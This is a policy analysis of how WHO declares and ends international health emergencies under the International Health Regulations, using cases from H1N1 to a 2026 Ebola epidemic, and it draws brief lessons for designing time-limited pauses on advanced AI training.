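# WHO emergency committees and expiring temporary recommendations under the International Health Regulations, and what they imply for time-limited AI training pauses

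## What the International Health Regulations are and who decides under them

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding international rules on detecting, reporting and responding to health risks that cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, administers them, and nearly every state is a party to them. Under their best-known provision, the head of WHO, the Director-General, can make a formal finding, called a determination, that an outbreak or other event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The event has to be extraordinary, put other states at risk through the spread of disease, and be one that might need a coordinated international response. Because the spread only has to be a risk, an outbreak can qualify while it is still inside one country.

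After a determination, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations to governments on matters such as vaccination, contact tracing and the screening of travellers. These expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

Anyone who wants to stop a risky activity for a limited time has to settle who can order the halt, how much evidence they need, and what happens when it expires. Proposals for a training pause, meaning a halt of stated length to the training of advanced AI models, must answer the same questions. The International Health Regulations are a useful comparison because Directors-General of the World Health Organization have declared nine emergencies under them since 2009, and the results are on record.

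### How the rules bind a state

WHO's constitution allows the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, to adopt regulations such as the IHR. Most treaties bind only the states that ratify them, but these regulations bind every member state that does not reject them before a deadline. A state may also accept them with a reservation, which exempts it from a particular part, as long as the reservation is compatible with the regulations' purpose. If a third of the other states object and the reserving state does not withdraw the reservation, the Assembly can refuse it by majority vote.

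States had 18 months to reject the original 2005 text, which took effect after 24 months. In 2022, the Assembly shortened these periods to 10 and 12 months for later amendments. The shorter periods applied to the most recent amendments, which WHO sent to states on 19 September 2024 (*Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). Most governments therefore had until 19 July 2025 to object, and the new text took effect on 19 September 2025. A late rejection has no effect.

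The method produces very wide membership. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) counted 196 States Parties (states bound by the IHR), including all 194 countries that then belonged to WHO. Palestine became the 197th in December 2025.

### The 2005 rewrite and the 2024 amendments

The Assembly adopted the first version in 1951 as the International Sanitary Regulations and renamed it in 1969. By the end of the 20th century, governments had to report only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. In 2003, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and sometimes fatal lung infection that was not on the list, spread between continents.

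The World Health Assembly rewrote the regulations in 2005, and the new text took effect in June 2007. It covered any event that could spread disease internationally, whatever its origin, instead of a closed list of diseases. It required each state to build basic surveillance and response capacity, and it let WHO act on reports from non-government sources after asking the state concerned to verify them. It also created the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

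COVID-19 prompted the next revision, which Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits the United States with starting. The Assembly received more than 300 proposals from member states and on 1 June 2024 adopted a much smaller set by consensus. The main change is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets, or is at high risk of meeting, each of three conditions: wide geographical spread, health systems beyond their capacity, and substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid international action across whole governments and societies. The Director-General declares it through the same procedure as an ordinary PHEIC. Member states rejected a proposal for a lower level, an "early action alert" for events that fall short of a PHEIC, so there is still no formal step between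 routine monitoring and a PHEIC.

Other amendments respond to complaints from developing countries that they supplied outbreak data and then waited for vaccines. WHO must now work to remove barriers to medicines and vaccines during an emergency, and a new mechanism is supposed to coordinate financing, though it has no dedicated fund.

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) did so mostly because of timing, telling WHO that their domestic approval procedures would not finish in time. Austria called its rejection preliminary, and Brazil promised to seek quick approval from its Congress. A state can withdraw a rejection at any time. Burci reads the other four rejections, by Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States, as political and traces most of them to a belief that the IHR intrude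 on national sovereignty.

Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia have later deadlines because they rejected the 2022 change that shortened them. The 2024 amendments take effect for these states on 19 September 2026 unless they objected by 19 March 2026. The Netherlands also rejected the 2022 change, and it rejected the 2024 amendments ahead of the March deadline. Eight other states, including France, Ireland and South Africa, accepted the amendments but asked for up to a year more to adjust their laws.

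In hindsight, Burci wonders whether shortening the deadlines was wise, and the seven procedural rejections support his doubt. An opt-out rule brings amendments into force quickly, but a government whose parliament needs more than ten months has to reject them to avoid being bound before parliament decides. As a result, different versions of the IHR now apply to different states. If a Director-General declared a pandemic emergency tomorrow, some governments would face an alert level they have never accepted.

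### Where the United States stands

President Trump announced on 20 January 2025 that the United States would leave WHO. A year later the US government declared the withdrawal complete in a notice from its public health agency, CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). The government blamed WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its exposure to political influence from member states. Without the United States, WHO has 193 members, according to *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* by KFF, a US health policy research group.

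WHO replied that it regretted the US decision to withdraw, and it referred the legal questions to its Executive Board and the May 2026 Assembly. According to the legal analysis site Just Security, the Director-General concluded in a report that members have no general right to withdraw, partly because WHO refused to accept the departure of seven Soviet-bloc states in 1949 and 1950. When Congress authorised membership in 1948, it also made payment of outstanding dues a condition of leaving, and the United States had not paid.

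A state can be a party to the IHR without being a member of WHO, as the Holy See is. States that joined the IHR as non-members can withdraw with six months' notice, but the IHR have no provision for a member that leaves WHO. The text therefore leaves open whether the 2005 rules still bind the United States after its withdrawal from WHO. The 2024 amendments do not bind it, because the US government rejected them in July 2025 under the IHR's own procedure.

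### Who does what

The process normally starts when health officials in the state where an event occurs assess whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment and keep sending case counts, laboratory results and details of its response. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks the government to verify it, the government must reply within 24 hours.

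The Director-General must also consult the affected state before determining whether there is an emergency. The state may present its case to the experts, who should include at least one person it has nominated, and it may later propose that the emergency end. It has no veto, because if it and the Director-General cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General takes the question to the experts anyway. The state may not ask them to postpone the meeting.

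Those experts form the Emergency Committee. The Director-General convenes one for a particular event and asks it whether the event is a PHEIC, whether an existing PHEIC is over, and what the temporary recommendations should contain. The committee cannot take up an event on its own. It elects its own chair and writes a short report after each meeting, but it depends on the Director-General for nearly everything else, including its agenda, the draft recommendations, and its members, whom the Director-General picks from a standing roster.

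The Director-General alone makes the final decision. The IHR require the Director-General to consider the affected state's information, the four-question test, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health and to international traffic. They do not rank these factors, and the Director-General may lawfully depart from the committee's advice. As a check on this power, the Director-General must send every State Party the decision, the committee's views and the names of its members, and then release them to the public, so any disagreement is visible.

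A second expert body, the Review Committee, works more slowly and advises on amendments, on how the IHR are functioning, and on standing recommendations, which are WHO's advice for persistent health risks. It decides by majority, and members who disagree may attach a written dissent. The IHR contain no such voting rule for the Emergency Committee.

The World Health Assembly adopts and amends the rules, reviews how they work and receives each standing recommendation for consideration. It has no part in deciding whether an emergency exists or has ended. Until recently it was also the only forum where governments could discuss implementation, usually for a few hours a year. The 2024 amendments added a committee of all States Parties to discuss it, which is due to hold its first meeting by September 2026. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body with more power over compliance.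 African states wanted a more political forum and largely got one. The text describes the committee as "facilitative and consultative in nature only".

### Binding rules, non-binding advice

The IHR are binding law, including the duties to notify, verify, maintain surveillance and share information. Enforcement is weak, and there are no sanctions. A government with a complaint against another can negotiate, ask the Director-General to help settle the matter, or go to arbitration if both sides have accepted it.

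Temporary recommendations, by contrast, are "non-binding advice" under Article 1, which uses the same words for standing recommendations. A government does not break the IHR by ignoring WHO's advice on, say, vaccinating travellers. The IHR do limit a government's own measures when they go further than the advice, for example with an entry ban.

A determination still has legal effects. It requires the Director-General to issue recommendations, it allows WHO to share with all states information it received in confidence, and since September 2025 it has triggered WHO's duties on access to medicines and vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in 2025, has no procedure of its own for declaring an emergency and relies on this one.

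Temporary recommendations under the IHR are advice that expires after three months. The IHR have no procedure for WHO to issue temporary binding orders to governments. A training pause that companies had to obey would need legal force that temporary recommendations have never had.

### The nine emergencies since 2009

| Emergency | Determined | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15½ months |
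| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Continuing | Over 12 years |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | Nearly 20 months |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9½ months |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
| Mpox (first) | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9½ months |
| Mpox (second) | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Nearly 13 months |
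| Bundibugyo Ebola | 2026, in an outbreak that began in May | Continuing | Under 7 months so far |

Seven of the nine emergencies have ended, and the typical one lasted about a year. Even the shortest, Zika and the first mpox emergency, lasted more than three times as long as a single set of temporary recommendations, and renewal has been normal in every emergency.

The newest emergency concerns Bundibugyo virus, one of several that cause Ebola disease. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November 2026. The outbreak had also spread to Kenya and Nigeria, but neither had reported new cases since early November. The Emergency Committee met for the third time on 17 November, and the Director-General agreed the next day with its advice that the PHEIC should continue. WHO (2026) published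 updated recommendations on 27 November.

The polio emergency, now in its thirteenth year, is the outlier. Vax Before Travel's *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission* (2026) reported that polio remained a PHEIC after the committee's forty-fourth meeting, in January 2026. At that meeting the members also agreed unanimously that it was not a pandemic emergency. The Director-General extended the recommendations again after the forty-fifth meeting, in May 2026. That is the latest decision on the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* page, which gives no end date for the emergency.

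## Declaring an emergency while the evidence is incomplete

### From a local report to WHO

The procedure usually begins when a clinic or local health office notices unusual illness or deaths. Each state must have officials who can assess an urgent report within 48 hours. If the event qualifies, they have another 24 hours to notify WHO.

Countries assess an event with the four questions in Annex 2 of the IHR. They must report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza to WHO without going through the questions. Cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases always go through the questions, as does any event of unknown cause that might matter internationally. The 2024 amendments added to this second group clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, which is how COVID-19 first appeared in Wuhan.

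Under Annex 2 of the regulations, a country must notify WHO of an event if officials answer yes to any two of four questions, and they do not have to wait for laboratory confirmation. The annex's non-binding examples of a serious event include cases among health staff, failing treatment, and a significant risk with few or no known human cases.

The text WHO sent to governments in 2024 says that officials who know too little to answer the questions "should" consult WHO anyway, where the older version said only that they "may". Similarly, if a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess an event and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other states, where the older version said it "may".

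In 2026, limited laboratory testing delayed confirmation of an Ebola outbreak in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). According to a WHO outbreak bulletin (WHO, 2026), the presumed first patient developed symptoms on 25 April. WHO received a signal of suspected cases on 5 May and sent a team, but the first samples tested negative. *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the usual test kits detect Zaire, the most common Ebola virus, but not Bundibugyo, which caused this outbreak. Samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa, to the only laboratory in the country that could detect Bundibugyo. It confirmed the virus on 14 May, 19 days after the presumed first patient fell ill, and WHO staff suspected that the outbreak was already a couple of months old.

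The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that WHO supports a country's surveillance and does not replace it. That is correct under the IHR, but it limits the system, because WHO can determine an emergency only after somebody has recognised the event. The DRC could have notified WHO of the unexplained deaths under Annex 2 before any test came back positive, since four health workers had died within four days at one hospital.

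### A test of likelihood

To qualify as a PHEIC under Article 1, an extraordinary event must pose a risk to other states and potentially require a coordinated response. Both conditions concern what might happen. The IHR define a public health risk as "a likelihood of an event that may affect adversely the health of human populations", so the first condition requires only a likelihood of something that may do harm. Because the second condition includes the word "potentially", nobody has to show that one country cannot cope alone. There is no numerical threshold for cases, deaths or countries.

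"Extraordinary" is vaguer, because the IHR do not define it. Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a presentation from WHO's IHR secretariat, explains it as "unusual/unexpected". The same presentation paraphrases the second condition as "requires coordinated international response", dropping "potentially". In giving his reasons in May 2026, the Director-General also said that the event "requires" international coordination. A committee that works from this paraphrase applies a stricter test than the one governments adopted.

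The evidence rules are flexible too. The IHR define scientific evidence as information "furnishing a level of proof" by accepted scientific methods, but the Director-General need only consider the evidence available, along with "other relevant information". Counts of suspected cases and reports of unexplained deaths can therefore support a determination.

A rule for halting AI training would need the same choice of wording. If the rule required only a likelihood of serious harm, the body applying it could act on a worrying test result instead of having to wait until harm had occurred.

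### Two routes to a determination

A Director-General who thinks an emergency is occurring first consults the government of the affected state. If the government agrees, Article 12 requires the Director-General to ask the Emergency Committee what to recommend. If the Director-General and the government cannot agree within 48 hours, the committee must also consider whether there is an emergency.

For 17 years Directors-General did not use this distinction. Even when the affected state had no objection, they asked the committee whether the event was a PHEIC and waited for its answer. On 17 May 2026, Tedros determined that the Ebola outbreak in the DRC and Uganda was a PHEIC after consulting the two countries' health ministers. The committee met on 19 May. In remarks that WHO (2026) published the next day, Tedros said this was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening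 a committee.

In all eight emergencies, the committee met before the determination or on the same day. The H1N1 committee met on 25 April 2009, the day of the determination. The polio committee met a week before the determination in 2014, and the COVID-19 and first mpox committees had each met twice by the time of the determination. WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, on the 2018–2020 outbreak, dates that determination to the committee's fourth meeting. The pattern also holds for the West Africa, Zika and second mpox emergencies.

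It is less clear than Tedros suggested that the IHR allow this. He relied on the second paragraph of Article 12, under which the committee is left to advise on recommendations if the government agrees that the event is a PHEIC. But under the fourth paragraph, the Director-General "shall consider" the committee's advice in determining whether an event is a PHEIC, and on 17 May there was no advice to consider. The two paragraphs can be reconciled by reading the fourth as a duty to weigh the advice if it exists. A stricter reader would say that the committee must always meet first, and that the second paragraph only describes what else it is asked.

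The first reading is more convincing, since the 48-hour rule would have little purpose if the committee had to meet first in every case.

The committee agreed with Tedros, so nobody had to settle the point. Its chair, Lucille Blumberg, told reporters that it had mainly aimed "to support the decision" and to decide whether the event was a PHEIC. Her remark illustrates the drawback of the faster route. Experts who meet after a public declaration can still disagree, but only by contradicting an alarm that governments are already acting on.

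### What the Director-General knew on 17 May

The evidence was limited and partly wrong. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri as of 16 May. Uganda had also confirmed two cases in Kampala within 24 hours of each other, in travellers from the DRC with no apparent link. The first version of the statement reported another confirmed case in Kinshasa, but a second test came back negative and WHO withdrew the case the same day. Two days before the statement, Tedros had said there were 13 confirmed cases, but the statement reports eight positives among 13 samples.

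Those 13 samples were among the strongest evidence. Eight were positive, a rate of 62 per cent, which would mean about 150 infections if it held across the 246 suspected cases. With so few samples, a standard 95 per cent interval is wide, running from about 35 to 82 per cent, or roughly 90 to 200 infections. The samples were not chosen at random either, so the true figure could lie outside that range. Still, even the low end is more than ten times the confirmed count.

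Tedros drew the same inference, though he did not publish a calculation like this. The high share of positive samples, the Kampala cases and the clusters of deaths across Ituri all suggested that the outbreak was much larger than recorded. The two travellers with no apparent link were especially strong evidence, because a small outbreak is unlikely to export two unconnected cases in a day. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment for Bundibugyo, and the affected area had fighting, displaced people and heavy traffic to and from its mines.

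Uncertainty about the outbreak's size was therefore a reason to declare an emergency. By 21 May the DRC had 83 confirmed and 746 suspected cases.

The early determination did not contain the epidemic. Tedros made it two days after the DRC declared the outbreak, whereas in the 2018–2020 epidemic in the same region the gap was nearly a year. By 24 November 2026 the DRC had reported over 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic ever. On day 100, The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) called for faster work on public health measures, financing and access to outbreak tools. An early determination gives other people an earlier chance to act, but here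 the virus had already been spreading for weeks in a war zone.

### Earlier hard calls

According to Dolea, Directors-General had convened committees for ten events by 2023 and determined that seven of them were emergencies. The other three were MERS, yellow fever in 2016 and a small Ebola outbreak in the DRC's Équateur province in 2018. The table compares the most disputed decisions with the one from May 2026.

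| Event | First committee meeting | Determination | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | Same day |
| MERS | 9 July 2013 | Never | Ten meetings |
| Ebola, North Kivu and Ituri | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 9 months |
| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 8 days |
| Mpox (first) | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 1 month |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | Determined 2 days before the meeting |

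In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus was spreading in Mexico and the United States, and nobody knew how deadly it was. Mexico had reported severe pneumonia in young adults, while most of the known American cases were mild. The virus spread worldwide but killed a much smaller share of the people it infected than planners had feared. Researchers later estimated that it caused about 150,000 to 575,000 deaths in its first year, within or below the range for seasonal influenza, though a larger share of the deaths were among the young.

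In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. Much of the criticism concerned WHO's move on 11 June 2009 to the top phase of its separate pandemic scale, which activated some governments' contracts to buy vaccines, rather than the PHEIC determination in April 2009. That determination rested on the risk that a new virus would spread, and it did spread. WHO's mistake was letting governments plan for a severe pandemic for months after the evidence pointed to a moderate one.

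Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus infection first identified in 2012, kills roughly a third of known patients. The WHO emergency committee on MERS met ten times between July 2013 and September 2015 and each time advised against declaring an emergency. It lacked good evidence on how people caught the virus and whether it could keep spreading between them. In May 2014, after a surge in Saudi Arabia, the committee agreed that the situation had become more serious but saw no sign of sustained transmission between people. A year later, one infected traveller started an outbreak in South Korean hospitals that caused 186 cases and 38 deaths, and the committee again advised against declaring an emergency.

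Later events have mostly supported the committee's view of the biology. Camels still pass the virus to people, and it spreads in hospitals and households, but there has been no sustained transmission in the wider community. The committee's legal reasoning is harder to defend. Article 1 does not require sustained transmission, and an outbreak of that size in a second region, started by a single traveller, looks like an extraordinary event with a risk of international spread.

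During the 2018–2019 Ebola outbreak in the DRC, the committee declined to advise declaring a PHEIC in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. Until June, it was unclear whether the virus would leave the country. That month, members of one family fell ill in Uganda, but the committee still held that the event did not meet all the criteria. Its acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, explained that members saw little to gain from a declaration and potentially much to lose, because other governments might respond by closing borders and cutting trade. In mid-July a patient reached Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border, and the committee changed its advice.

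The epidemic eventually caused about 3,470 cases and 2,290 deaths, almost all of them inside the DRC. The test for an emergency is whether there is a risk, and Uganda's cases had already shown that there was, so the absence of the feared regional epidemic does not justify the refusals. The definition also does not include the harm a declaration might cause. The committee's best textual support is the requirement that the Director-General also assess "the risk of interference with international traffic", but that phrase more naturally refers to the effects of the outbreak than to those of declaring it.

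**COVID-19.** On 3 January 2020, China answered WHO's request to verify a cluster of pneumonia cases. The committee met on 22 January and split almost evenly on whether the event was a PHEIC. Tedros reconvened it the next day, after China locked down Wuhan, and invited Japan, South Korea and Thailand to describe their cases. The committee then advised that the event was not yet a PHEIC, and Tedros accepted the advice.

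At that point there was no evidence of transmission between people outside China. A week later there were 83 cases in 18 other countries and local transmission in three of them. The committee advised declaring a PHEIC on 30 January, and Tedros agreed. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the COVID-19 response at the request of governments, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak probably met the criteria by the first meeting. That seems right, because local transmission abroad is proof of international spread and the IHR require only a risk of it. It is unclear how much the week's delay mattered, since many governments did little for most of February even after the declaration.

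The United Kingdom notified WHO of an mpox case on 7 May 2022, and the virus was soon spreading in countries that had never had local transmission. On 23 June the committee advised against a PHEIC and asked for close monitoring. Dolea's account records only that members "did not reach consensus" at the second meeting, on 21 July, but press reports at the time put the count at nine against and six in favour. Two days later Tedros determined that the outbreak was a PHEIC, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

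By then more than 16,000 people in 75 countries and territories had fallen ill and five had died. Members who opposed the declaration could point to the low death toll and the concentration of cases among men who have sex with men, and some feared stigma. It was unclear whether the virus would spread to the wider population. It largely did not, and cases fell from August. When the emergency ended in May 2023, countries had reported about 87,000 cases and 140 deaths. Those figures do not prove either side right, since vaccination and changes in behaviour also reduced transmission.

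### Secrecy, politics and a yes-or-no alarm

In several of these cases, committees waited for conditions that the IHR do not require, such as sustained transmission for MERS and local transmission abroad for COVID-19. Outsiders often could not tell why, which is a long-standing complaint about the system. During the H1N1 pandemic, WHO kept the names of the committee's members secret until the emergency was over, and critics suspected that the drug industry had influenced the advice. In 2011, a Review Committee reported no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy, which had left WHO unable to answer the charge at the time.

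A later Review Committee, which examined the IHR during COVID-19, wanted WHO to publish how it decides to convene an emergency committee and to give governments all the documents that its members receive. It also wanted the emergency committee's statements to follow a standard template that covers the reasons, the evidence and any dissenting views, and it said members should not have to reach a consensus.

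WHO adopted much of this. Dolea reports that statements now follow a single template and that the committee's report to the Director-General includes divergent views without naming who held them. The 2024 amendments then wrote some of it into law. The Director-General must now give states the committee's composition and the evidence behind each recommendation, neither of which the older Article 49 mentioned. Anonymous dissent is a reasonable compromise because named members might face pressure from their own governments, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a member's vote matched their government's position.

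The evidence of political influence is strongest for West Africa in 2014. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials worried, two months before the determination, that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. After January 2020 the US government and others accused WHO of deferring to China. The committee's split that month offers another, compatible explanation, since experts who had seen the same data disagreed about it.

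An affected state has no veto, cannot delay the meeting, and usually supplies one expert among a dozen or more, as WHO's defenders can point out. But WHO still depends on governments for information. In the May 2026 determination, Tedros thanked the leaders of the DRC and Uganda for their "frankness in assessing the risk". Because WHO will need a government's next report, a Director-General has good reason to reward its frankness and avoid embarrassing it.

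The last complaint is that the system has no intermediate level of alert. The Director-General cannot issue temporary recommendations before determining that an event is a PHEIC, however worrying the event is. The COVID-19 Review Committee proposed a public World Alert and Response Notice for events that need urgent action but fall short of a PHEIC. It would have included WHO's risk assessment and the specific steps countries should take. In Dolea's presentation, WHO replied that announcing a committee meeting on its information site for governments "constitutes an 'alert' already".

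News that a committee will meet attracts attention, and WHO did advise countries throughout the MERS years, but a meeting notice does not tell a health ministry what to do. It also does not show whether members narrowly decided against declaring an emergency or dismissed the idea quickly. Governments could have added a lower alert level in the 2024 amendments but refused, so in most of the hard cases WHO must still choose between declaring an emergency and not declaring one.

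### The pandemic emergency and the 2026 epidemic

Governments instead added a level above the PHEIC. Since September 2025, a Director-General who determines a PHEIC must also decide whether it meets the conditions for a pandemic emergency, which concern geographical spread, health systems, disruption and the need for wider action. The disease must spread widely "to and within multiple States" and overstretch health systems "in those States".

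The conditions on spread, health systems and disruption still allow action on a forecast, but a pandemic emergency requires at least a high risk on each of the three, while an ordinary PHEIC requires only a risk. The legal consequences hardly differ. The articles on WHO's response, on access to medicines and vaccines and on temporary recommendations apply to a PHEIC "including a pandemic emergency", so the higher level serves mainly as a stronger signal.

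The Ebola outbreak was the first new PHEIC after the change. Tedros determined on 17 May that it did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. His statement gave numbered reasons for the PHEIC but none for this second decision. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that the committee agreed on both points, also without explanation. The template that was supposed to make the reasoning visible had not yet been extended to decisions about pandemic emergencies.

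The likely reason in May was the condition on geographical spread. WHO rated the risk as very high in the DRC, high in Uganda and the region, and low in the rest of the world. Uganda had two imported cases and no onward transmission. Bundibugyo spreads through direct contact with body fluids, and people are not usually infectious before they have symptoms, so health workers can stop it by tracing and isolating contacts where they can reach them. It is therefore much less likely than a respiratory virus to spread within many countries.

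The August decision was harder. By 12 August WHO had counted 4,665 confirmed cases and 2,184 deaths, and the most recent reporting week had been the worst so far. The committee met on 18 August and advised that the epidemic was still a PHEIC and still not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). In WHO's summary, the members also called the rapid growth in the DRC a matter "of grave concern". The situation outside the DRC had improved. Uganda had contained its cases by mid-July, and France had found no further infections after an imported case in June.

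Both judgements can hold because of how the conditions are worded. The DRC's health system was clearly beyond its capacity, but the test concerns wide spread across multiple states and the capacity of their health systems. An epidemic can kill thousands of people in one country and never qualify. This is a defensible choice for a pandemic alarm, but it makes the highest level of alert a poor guide to how much suffering an epidemic causes or how much help a country needs.

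By October it was debatable whether the condition on spread had been met. A high risk of wide spread would have been enough to meet it. Xinhua's *WHO urges coordinated action as Ebola poses regional threat in Africa* (2026) reported nine cases in Kenya, one in Nigeria and infections in eight of the DRC's 26 provinces. Jean Kaseya, who heads the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, called this the most geographically widespread Ebola epidemic on record. But neither Kenya nor Nigeria reported new cases after early November, and on 18 November Tedros, again following the committee's advice, kept the epidemic at the level of a PHEIC.

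## Writing recommendations that match the risk

After determining that a public health emergency of international concern exists, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, though Article 15 of the IHR sets no deadline for issuing them. WHO can address them to the states where the disease is spreading, to other states, or to both. The recommendations aim to limit the international spread of disease and to avoid unnecessary interference with the movement of people and goods across borders, and these aims often conflict.

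### What WHO can ask for

Article 18 gives a non-exhaustive list of possible advice. For people, the advice ranges from "no specific health measures" to refusal of entry, with checks of travel history, medical examinations, vaccination, contact tracing and quarantine in between. For goods and vehicles, it ranges from checking a cargo manifest to destroying contaminated cargo or refusing it entry.

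Refusal of entry on this menu is narrower than a travel ban because it covers only "affected" people, who are infected or contaminated, and "suspect" people, whom a government considers exposed or possibly exposed. A government could stretch "possibly exposed" to everyone arriving from a country. A separate item allows "restrictions on persons from affected areas", so WHO could lawfully recommend quite severe limits on travel if it thought the risk justified them.

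The 2024 amendments, in the text that WHO sent to governments, require recommendations to take into account, as appropriate, the need to keep supply chains open and to let health workers and people in humanitarian need travel.

WHO asks for much more than the measures the IHR lists. In May 2026 it advised the DRC and Uganda to pay health workers on time, negotiate security corridors so that responders could reach patients, and run clinical trials. These fit the IHR's definition of a temporary recommendation, even though they aren't border measures, because stopping an outbreak at its source also reduces international spread.

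### The least restrictive measure that works

Article 17 requires the Director-General to consider several factors before issuing, changing or ending recommendations, including the views of the states directly concerned, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence and, since 2024, whether countries can get the medicines and vaccines they need. In an emergency, the Director-General may spend less time on international standards and other organisations' activities.

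The most important item is that a measure should not restrict traffic and trade, or intrude on people, more than "reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of health protection". To apply this test, WHO has to assess the risk, decide how much protection it wants, identify feasible measures that would provide it, and choose the least restrictive and intrusive one.

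In May, the obvious alternative to suspending flights from the DRC was exit screening, with a questionnaire, a temperature check and a closer assessment of anyone with a fever. Bundibugyo takes two to 21 days to cause symptoms, so screening misses infected people who still feel well. They cannot yet infect anyone, but they may fall ill after landing. Screening is therefore inadequate if the aim is to have no imported cases, but combined with alert hospitals it can be enough to prevent an outbreak in the country of arrival.

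The IHR do not define the "appropriate" level of protection, and Article 17 does not specify who sets it. WHO's advice on Ebola makes sense only if some imported cases are tolerable. Much of the disagreement over border closures is therefore about how much risk a country should accept, a question that better data on the virus would not settle.

The results by late August are consistent with WHO's choice. WHO (2026) counted 5,794 confirmed cases in the DRC by 26 August. Outside Africa, it counted one confirmed case in France, plus two patients diagnosed in the DRC and treated in Germany. WHO had also investigated 76 reports of possible Ebola in 23 countries and territories, six of which proved correct. However, some governments had barred travellers by then, so these figures cannot show how well screening alone would have worked.

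The test also does not bind the Director-General, who has to consider it but may still choose a stricter measure. Article 17 does not mention extending recommendations, whereas the new duty in Article 13 to consider the supply of health products explicitly covers extensions. Read literally, the IHR let a Director-General extend recommendations unchanged without asking again whether milder measures would now be enough.

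### Three groups of countries

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026), the formal text of 22 May, divides states into three groups by risk.

| Group | WHO's risk rating | Main requests | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC and Uganda | Very high (DRC), high (Uganda) | Declare a health emergency, investigate alerts within 24 hours, follow contacts for 21 days, notify WHO of cases daily | Screen departing travellers; stop patients and their contacts from travelling abroad, except for medical evacuation |
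| States with a land border with either | High | Search actively for cases, secure access to laboratories, train rapid response teams, hold exercises | Share information on contacts who cross the border; prepare airports and ports for sick travellers |
| All other states | Low | Prepare hospitals and laboratories to recognise a case; prepare to bring home exposed nationals | Inform arriving travellers; discourage travel to areas with the virus |

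The DRC and Uganda received by far the longest list of recommendations, some of which were meant to make the others easier to bear. WHO asked them to give food, water and money to people under movement restrictions, let families attend burials, and keep malaria treatment and maternity care running.

A state can change groups without a new WHO decision. Once a state in either lower-risk group has a case, the full list of recommendations for affected states applies to it. WHO asked states that share a land border with an affected state to act even earlier, by treating a suspected case, a contact of a patient or a cluster of unexplained deaths as a health emergency. This design is sensible because the virus can cross a border in a day, while the committee has met only about every three months in 2026.

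The groups were crude. Uganda had only two imported cases but received the same list as the DRC. Although WHO noted the difference, it did not write a separate list. Uganda later confirmed 20 cases, so the longer list was probably the safer choice.

The ratings for the rest of Africa were less consistent. In May WHO rated the regional risk as high but put African countries without a land border with the DRC or Uganda in the low-risk group. On 14 August it resolved this inconsistency by rating the DRC's land neighbours as high risk and the rest of Africa as low. Kenya and Nigeria, the two countries that reported cases that autumn, do not border the DRC. Kenya had been rated high risk in May only because it borders Uganda. Land borders are a reasonable guide to where traders and miners will carry a disease, but a poor guide to where people who fly or pass through a third country will carry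 it.

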